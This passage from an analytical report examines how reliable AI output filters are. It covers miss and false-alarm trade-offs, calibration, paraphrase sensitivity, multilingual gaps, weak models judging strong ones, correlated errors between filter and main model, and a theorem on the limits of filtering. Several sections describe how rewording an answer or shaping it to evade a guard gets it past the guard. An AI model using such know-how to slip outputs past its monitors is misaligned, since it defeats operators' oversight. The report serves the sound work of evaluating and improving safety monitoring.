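where *p* is the prevalence, *f* the false-alarm rate, *m* the miss rate, and *λ* how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the six general models, this favours OLMo when harmful content makes up 5% of the traffic or less. But the formula should also include the option of having no filter, which costs *p* × *λ*. If both errors count equally and prevalence is 5%, OLMo costs 0.12 and no filter costs 0.05.

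When one in a thousand outputs is prohibited, Llama Guard 3 is worth using only if a miss is at least 73 times as bad as a false alarm, and WildGuard only if it is at least 147 times as bad. Those ratios are easy to accept for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but not for swear words.

The calculation assumes that the system withholds every flagged answer. If a flag only triggered a second check, Llama Guard 3 would escalate 4.9% of the answers, close to the share that Anthropic's probe escalates. The second check could clear most of the false alarms, but the 345 misses would remain.

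### Why live traffic may differ

The false-alarm rates used in the calculation are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. Benchmark designers choose harmless texts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, while most of a health service's answers are about appointments, rashes and diets. Even within Safety-Flag, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 7% on one benchmark and 36% on another. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused only 0.05% of real queries, although they enforced a much narrower policy.

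Miss rates could move in either direction. Some prohibited answers in live traffic are blatant, and others are the work of people who have tried several wordings until one got through. Answers may also be harder to judge than requests. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, a paper from 2025, gives figures for both in a system that researches a question and writes a report. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) had three general-purpose models act as the guard in turn:

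| Guard | Requests: false alarms / misses | Reports: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% / 45% | 4% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% / 36% | 4% / 57% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8% / 34% | 0% / 48% |

All three models raised false alarms less often on the finished reports, but two of them missed harmful content more often. None of them is small, so a weak filter can't fully explain why about half of the harmful reports were missed.

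An operator can easily measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, but the miss rate is harder. At the prevalence above, a random sample of 10,000 answers would contain only about ten prohibited ones. If the filter missed three of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from less than 10% to more than 60%. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring answers helps, provided the evaluator then weights the results to correct for it. But this finds few of the prohibited answers that the filter scored as clearly safe.

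Published comparisons of guards often report F1, which depends on the share of unsafe prompts in the test set as well as on the guard's error rates. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from Artificial Analysis, averages F1 over three public test sets with equal weight. In one of them, ToxicChat, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, while in another, XSTest, 44% are unsafe. A guard that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 5% of the safe ones in both sets would get an F1 of 70 on ToxicChat and 92 on XSTest.

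Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, and concludes that no single guard suits every product. It ran the tests in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently and publishes the instructions it used. All 7,232 test items are prompts. For guards that can also read an answer, Artificial Analysis left the answer part of the template empty, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about output filters.

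### Confident mistakes

An operator who reviews only doubtful cases never sees a mistake that the filter makes with 99% confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute such mistakes partly to guard models' training. Training usually rewards a guard for one correct word, "safe" or "unsafe", and the guard can often get that word right by reacting to a phrase such as "credit card details" and ignoring the rest of the text.

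Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round. It hides some of the words in an answer and estimates how likely those words are, first on the assumption that the answer is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. With *x* for the answer and *q* for the request,

*s* = ln *P*(*x* | *q*, unsafe) − ln *P*(*x* | *q*, safe)

and the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ). If the answer is three times as likely under "unsafe", *s* is 1.1 and the probability is 75%. This assumes that safe and unsafe answers are equally common, so the correction for prevalence applies here too. The method also takes more computation than a single verdict, because the guard repeats the estimate with three different sets of hidden words for each assumption.

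Over seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.088, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 came second with 0.095, WildGuard had 0.109, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 0.138. The lead over Llama Guard 3 is small, and calibration varied far more between test sets than between these guards. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 0.025 on one set of answers and 0.266 on another, so a temperature fitted on the first would help little on the second.

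ECE can also hide the worst mistakes. Lek and colleagues therefore also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), which penalises a mistake made with 99.9% confidence ten times as heavily as a prediction of 50%. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 0.127, but its negative log-likelihood was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.33 for LLaDA-Guard. A filter that answered "50%" every time would score 0.69, so Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than no information, although most of its verdicts were right.

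It is less clear whether LLaDA-Guard's calibration comes from its method. Lek and colleagues found the method more accurate than a version of the same model that gives a direct verdict, but that comparison didn't cover calibration.

In one test directly relevant to output filters, they attached each of 250 safe answers to a safe request and then to an unsafe one. The answer stayed the same, so a guard that classifies the answer should rarely change its classification. With the unsafe requests, the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate template for classifying answers.

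A filter could flag a good refusal because the request it refuses was dangerous. But giving an answer the same verdict whatever the request was can also be wrong. "Yes, that would work" is harmless after a question about a recipe but not after one about a poison. Anthropic merged its request and answer filters because an answer can look innocent on its own.

### The same meaning in other words

A guard can also change its verdict when only the wording of the answer changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give the example of two refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. (Scores near 1 mean "safe" here.)

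A small language model paraphrased a large number of answers, and six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families scored every version. Of the answers that a guard had scored as clearly unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. Of those it had scored as clearly safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it flagged. The first range is probably based on few answers, but the difference is large, and it favours anyone who can ask the main model to reword its answer.

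Some of these changes were justified because the paraphrase had changed the meaning. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked them, and in a test on a public set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the chosen cut-off had nearly the same meaning. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92% but accepted few pairs. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The original could be about keeping out a whole group of people, while the paraphrase sounds like security advice.

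As a remedy, Pinneri and Louizos train the guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. They need a target for each group, and the average turned out to be a poor choice because it pushed scores up until the guard called nearly everything safe. Their rule depends on the shape of the distribution. It converts the scores to log-odds and measures skewness from the quartiles *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃, where *Q*₂ is the median:

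skewness = (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

The target is the 25th percentile of the scores if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetrical. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their average is 0.50, which is on the threshold. The skewness is 0.80, so the target is 0.25, and training pulls the two high scores down towards the others.

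The training needs no labels, which saves money, but it treats the majority score as correct. If the guard had wrongly scored four of the five versions as safe and correctly flagged the fifth, the training would have taught it to score the fifth as safe too.

After training, the share of answers with a changed verdict, averaged over the clearly unsafe, doubtful and clearly safe groups, fell by between 45% and 81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and fell slightly for the sixth. A guard can be consistent without being accurate. The small version of ShieldGemma changed its verdicts far less often after training but was still right only 49% of the time.

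The results were more mixed on styles that had not appeared in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For three of the six guards, the share of clearly safe answers with at least one flagged version rose after training. For Granite Guardian's larger model, it rose from 19% to 27%.

Pinneri and Louizos also found a link with calibration. Their training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, which is useful. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, because it can't move a score across 0.5. It moves scores towards the middle, so many answers with stable verdicts then count as doubtful. This regrouping largely explains the apparent drop in changed verdicts after temperature scaling, such as the fall from 50% to 3% among ShieldGemma's doubtful answers.

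### Larger guards are not always more reliable

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters on 79,331 English prompts. The correlation between the logarithm of a guard's size and the share of unsafe prompts it caught was 0.21 (*p* = 0.48), so the data are compatible with no relation. They describe the relation as inverse, but the coefficient is positive. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters caught the most unsafe prompts, 84.0%, while the largest guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 24.9%.

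Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and it ranks first only if "controversial" counts as unsafe, which is how Harsh and colleagues scored it. Their figures imply that it then flagged 46% of the safe prompts. If "controversial" counts as safe, it catches 46.8% of the unsafe prompts and drops to tenth. Its false-alarm rate is then about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, so comparing the two is fairer. Qwen3Guard, the smaller model, still catches nearly twice as many unsafe prompts.

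The test may still be unfair to the larger guards. An automatic toxicity scorer labelled all of the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones, so a guard that disagrees with the scorer counts as wrong. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones, and swearing isn't on Meta's list of prohibited subjects. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the gpt-oss-safeguard models label content under a policy that the operator provides, so their results depend on that policy. The 20-billion-parameter version scored far higher in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests.

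Other results cast doubt on any simple rule. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 51% of breaches of European data-protection rules, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 33%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 6%. The smallest model caught close to half of the breaches of each of the 16 rules, as it would by guessing at random. Without its false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether it was recognising breaches or guessing.

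Within one family of guards, size more often helps. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards on requests, reasoning and final answers, finds that a larger base model consistently improves detection within a family. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard's average F1 rose from 80.0 with 0.6 billion parameters to 82.5 with 4 billion, but only to 82.8 with 8 billion. ShieldGemma is an exception, scoring 35.3, 74.6 and 35.7 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

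A larger version of the same guard is reasonable to try, but parameter count is a poor way to choose between guards from different companies because their policies, training data and thresholds differ too much.

### Languages and dialects

Most of these figures are for English. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested the largest ShieldGemma model on prompts asking for misinformation in eight languages. The model flagged 6% of the prompts in English, 5% in Turkish and Farsi, 4% in Arabic and French, 3% in Urdu, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. All the rates are low, probably because misinformation isn't one of the four kinds of harm ShieldGemma covers. The drop in languages with less training data is more informative than the levels, though it amounts to only a few prompts in a hundred. The smaller Llama Guard 3 did much better on the same task.

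A filter can also treat dialects of the same language differently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research that found that systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when the text never mentions race. One possible reason is that such text is rare in training data, partly because data-cleaning filters remove it.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a related pattern in emotion-detection models. On texts with many features of African American Vernacular English, the best models more often detected anger and disgust that weren't there and more often missed joy. These models aren't guards, but a guard that mistook a friendly message for an angry one could flag it.

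Hu gives no separate results for dialects or groups of people, and an overall rate can hide differences between them. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts from 95% of a service's users and 5% of those from the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is only 1.2%, even though it wrongly flags the smaller group's harmless texts five times as often.

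## Can a weaker model judge what a stronger one writes?

A test set shows how often a filter is wrong about the texts in that set. An operator who expects similar results on the answers of a much stronger main model relies on four further premises:

1. Recognising prohibited content takes less ability than producing it.
2. Whatever makes a text prohibited is visible in the text and the conversation around it.
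3. The filter model does not fail on the same texts as the main model.
4. The main model's answers resemble the texts that the filter learned from.

If any of them is false, the filter may miss far more than its benchmark results suggest. A more capable filter would help mainly with the first.

### Checking can be easier than writing

A guard model's task is easier than mastering the subject of the text it checks, much as confirming that two primes multiply to a given product can be far easier than finding the primes from the product. To label the health service's instructions draft, the model has to recognise that the text gives directions for something the policy prohibits. It doesn't need to determine whether the directions would work, and it can flag faulty ones too.

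A small model did better than a large one at one kind of checking. In *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a main model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited the ones it used. A smaller verifier model then answered the same question from only the cited passages. If the two answers shared enough pairs of adjacent words, the software accepted the main model's version. Otherwise it kept the statements that both answers supported, added new passages and had the main model try again, for up to four rounds.

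The table gives results for questions that each have several correct answers. Each score is the average of four measures of correctness and citation quality. Tulu 2 is an open model, and text-unicorn is a Google model from 2023.

| Verifier | Main model: GPT-3.5 | Main model: text-unicorn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 23.7 | 27.5 |
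| Tulu 2, 70 billion | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| The main model itself | 22.0 | 27.2 |

Hsu and colleagues attribute the result to what large models have memorized. A large verifier may have memorized who recorded a song, so it gives the right answer even if the cited passage never mentions the singer. A small verifier depends more on the passage and gets the answer wrong, which exposes the bad citation. When the 13-billion-parameter verifier could read everything the main model had read, the text-unicorn score fell from 27.5 to 25.6.

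The margins are small, and the 7-billion-parameter verifier did worse than the 13-billion one, so shrinking the verifier stops helping at some point. CaLM's verifier checks whether sources support an answer, whereas a guard gains nothing from knowing less about poisons. The lesson for an output filter is that a weak model can check well if it is given the evidence.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges, including Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5, that chose between two possible answers to a question. When the question was about an article, every judge was most accurate if it read the article itself. Even the weakest judge was less accurate when it relied instead on arguments from the stronger Gemini Pro 1.5, which had read the article. An output filter reads the whole draft, so in this respect it resembles the judges that read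 the article.

The judges did badly when they relied on one strong model's argument. In open consultancy, Gemini chose the answer it judged correct and argued for it, and the judge could ask questions. The judges were about as easily convinced when Gemini was wrong as when it was right. On questions without an article, Gemini chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that accepted 90% of its answers, whether or not they were correct, would be right 77% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1) but would catch only one mistake in ten.

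The judges caught more of the mistakes when a second copy of Gemini argued the opposite side, but they also rejected more correct answers. An output filter normally has no second model arguing the opposite side. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average, which would partly explain the judges' failure.

### Stronger writers make less visible mistakes

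Newer evidence suggests that the advantage of checking shrinks as the writer improves. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then each model checked the solutions of all 15. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B, a newer and more capable model.

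Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions from weak models contain surface errors, such as contradictions, more often than those from strong models. A strong model may overlook a case and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks sound. Better checkers did not always help. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the writer was a strong model, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters.

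These results concern wrong answers, so they apply most directly to policies against falsehood. To catch a wrong voting date or dose, a filter needs the correct information, and it may be weakest where the main model's mistake is most convincing. Other prohibited answers need not be wrong. Dangerous instructions are more dangerous if they are correct, and clear, competent instructions may be easier to recognise than muddled ones.

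### Specialist content

A filter can also fail because it misinterprets specialist terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors. A filter that recognizes only the everyday meaning of "haircut" would probably pass the request.

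They built a test of 2,275 financial, medical and legal items, some with answers and some without, and trained their own guard, ExpGuard. The table compares F1 on the specialist answers with average F1 on five public tests of answers.

| Guard | Parameters | All specialist answers | Medical answers | Public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 7 billion | 92.7 | 86.2 | 78.5 |
| Aegis (stricter version) | 7 billion | 87.2 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
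| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 84.2 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 77.4 | 62.8 | 78.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 9.3 | 20.7 | 58.0 |

The results only partly fit the idea that guards lack expertise. WildGuard had the best average on the public tests and scored 16 points lower on medical answers, but Llama Guard 3 and Aegis scored higher on the specialist answers than on the public tests. ShieldGemma's sharp drop may have more to do with its policy, which has no category for bad professional advice. The share of harmful texts also differs between test sets, which affects F1, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

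ExpGuard is no larger than WildGuard, so a small model can evidently do well on this material. It is less clear that specialist training is the reason. When Choi and colleagues left the specialist examples out of ExpGuard's training, its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on specialist requests, but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on answers. Perhaps a guard can often tell that an answer complies with a dubious request without understanding the subject.

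The test may also leave out the hardest cases. Three language models labelled the items, and Choi and colleagues discarded any item given three different labels. They also describe removing items whose label contradicted the intended one. An item whose danger all three models missed would therefore probably have been removed. People with banking experience then checked the financial labels and agreed with nearly all of them, but no medical or legal experts checked the medical and legal labels. The medical results, which would interest a health service most, therefore rest on the judgement of language models.

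### Harm that is not in the text

The slur in the history draft is a fairly easy case because the draft contains the evidence a filter needs: the word, the quotation marks and the sentence that names the speaker. A filter may still misjudge this evidence, but a better one would not need more information.

Judging one of Choi and colleagues' medical examples requires outside knowledge. The answer politely explains, step by step, how to give a patient an enema of nutrient solution, and it recommends sterile equipment. But the solutions it names are made for intravenous use. Giving them as an enema is not standard practice and risks infection and a disturbed salt balance. A nurse could recognise the problem from the text, and so could a filter with enough medical training.

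In other cases, even an expert could not tell from the text whether an answer is dangerous. If 1,000 people ask at what temperature to store a bacterial culture, they could all get the same correct answer. For 999 of them, it is harmless textbook information. The other person has the culture, the equipment and a plan to hurt people, and lacks only this figure. The filter receives identical texts, so it must either block all 1,000 answers or let the dangerous one through.

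A stronger filter would not help here, and the main model would have the same difficulty. The operator can change the policy so that the subject alone determines whether content is blocked, as Anthropic did when it blocked most of biology on Fable 5. It can also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as that provided by Anthropic's verification programme for life-science organisations or OpenAI's checks for patterns across several conversations.

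Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on facts it leaves out. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, imagine a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics to cut costs. Whether this amounts to discrimination depends partly on who those clients are. A filter would need to work out the plan's consequences, which could be as hard as writing the plan.

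### Failing on the same texts

The harm that reaches readers depends on both models:

*P*(harm reaches the reader) = *P*(main model writes prohibited text) × *P*(filter passes it | main model wrote it)

The second factor is the filter's miss rate on the prohibited texts that the main model writes. A benchmark measures the miss rate on a different set of texts.

The difference can be large because the main model has usually been trained to refuse. In an invented example, users make 100,000 requests for prohibited content. Most are obvious, and the rest are technical requests whose harm is hard to see.

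| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Main model complies | 1,800 (2%) | 5,000 (50%) | 6,800 |
| Filter misses the answer | 72 (4%) | 3,200 (64%) | 3,272 |

On a benchmark with the same mix as the requests, the filter would have a miss rate of 10% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64%). An operator who applied that rate to the 6,800 prohibited answers would expect 680 to get through. The filter actually misses 3,272 of them, or 48%, because the main model has already refused nearly all the requests that would have been easy for the filter.

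A second filter with the opposite strengths would miss 64% of the obvious answers and 4% of the obscure ones. Its miss rate on the benchmark would be 58%, but behind this main model it would let through only 1,352 prohibited answers, fewer than half as many as the filter with the better score. The direct way to find out how well a filter works behind the main model is to test it on prohibited answers that the main model has written.

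Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Its name is CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the agreement between the two models, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models as accurate as these two. A result of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

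For plain yes-or-no verdicts, the measure depends only on how often both models are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this happens on 82% of texts (0.9² + 0.1²). Suppose that it actually happens on 91%. Then *κ* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of texts instead of 1%. More generally, if two models have the same error rate *e*, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

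*e* + *κ*(1 − *e*)

With *e* at 10% and *κ* at 0.5, this is 55%. If the main model's mistake is answering a request it should have refused, and the filter's mistake is passing that answer, a filter that misses 10% overall would miss more than half of the answers it is meant to catch.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a reason to be wary of using one leading model to check another. It applies less clearly to a small guard model, because the study compared models of similar ability. A small guard model may make different mistakes from the main model, though it will probably make more of them.

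Goel and colleagues' experiment with judges is closer to the filter's situation. Nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, and the effect was greater for smaller judges. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. The study found a correlation and did not test the effect of making a judge less similar to the models it scores.

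A filter from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

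Several filters voting together can also miss the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A service could use these differences between models by flagging a draft if any filter flags it, but it would then raise every filter's false alarms too.

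These studies all used questions with known answers, and none paired a main model with a guard that checks its output for prohibited content. They are a good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent, but they don't show how much the errors of a particular pair would overlap. The overlap could be small if the two systems work differently, as Anthropic's probe and its language-model filter do.

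### Answers unlike those in training

Developers of guards need thousands of harmful answers to train on, and current models mostly refuse to write them. Choi and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, because older models comply more readily. They used a newer and larger model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the refusals. This is practical, but the main models that services use in 2026 are far more capable than Mistral 7B. Their harmful answers may look different from Mistral 7B's, as strong models' wrong answers did in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

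Using two writers creates another risk. Every text by Gemma in this collection is a refusal and therefore harmless, while Mistral's texts can be harmful or harmless, so a guard could learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of safety. It would then be more likely to miss harmful answers from a strong main model that writes more like Gemma than like Mistral. Developers could check for this by having one model write both the refusals and the harmful answers in a test set.

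The test answers probably came from the same two models, in which case the score of 92.7 on specialist answers does not rule the problem out. Even a modest change in the input can matter, as it did when Li and colleagues' guards had to judge unfinished answers. If a user or the main model shapes an answer to get past the filter, results on ordinary answers do not show how well the filter will work.

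The obvious remedy is to label a sample of the main model's own answers, retrain the filter on them, and repeat this whenever the main model changes. Retraining a filter with a few hundred million parameters takes little compute. Finding enough prohibited answers to label is harder, because a well-trained main model seldom writes any.

### What a theorem can and cannot settle

Ball and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be language models for which no efficient outside filter can distinguish harmful requests or outputs from harmless ones. For requests, the proof applies to filters that run much faster than the main model. For outputs, it also applies to filters that use more computation than the main model.

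The theorem is about what can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and the theorem does not imply that a health service's main model behaves that way. It also gives no miss rate, so it is compatible with a filter that misses 1% of prohibited answers in ordinary traffic or one that misses half. Ball and colleagues also point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, as it is with many slurs and leaked telephone numbers.

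If the theorem's assumptions hold, no company can prove that its filter, working from the text alone, will catch harmful output from every possible main model. A guarantee would have to rest on knowledge of the particular main model, such as how it was built or what can be learned from its internal activations.

Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. This follows if safety means protection against every possible model, but not if it means fewer harmful answers, since the filter in the example above still stopped 3,528 of the 6,800 prohibited answers.

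They defend taking contrived cases seriously by citing the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which the thief used a weakness that people had regarded as theoretical. The comparison is fair when somebody has a reason to search for the one text that gets through the filter, as when they want instructions for a weapon. People who ask a health service about a rash have no such reason, so the filter's average error rates matter more for their conversations than its worst case.
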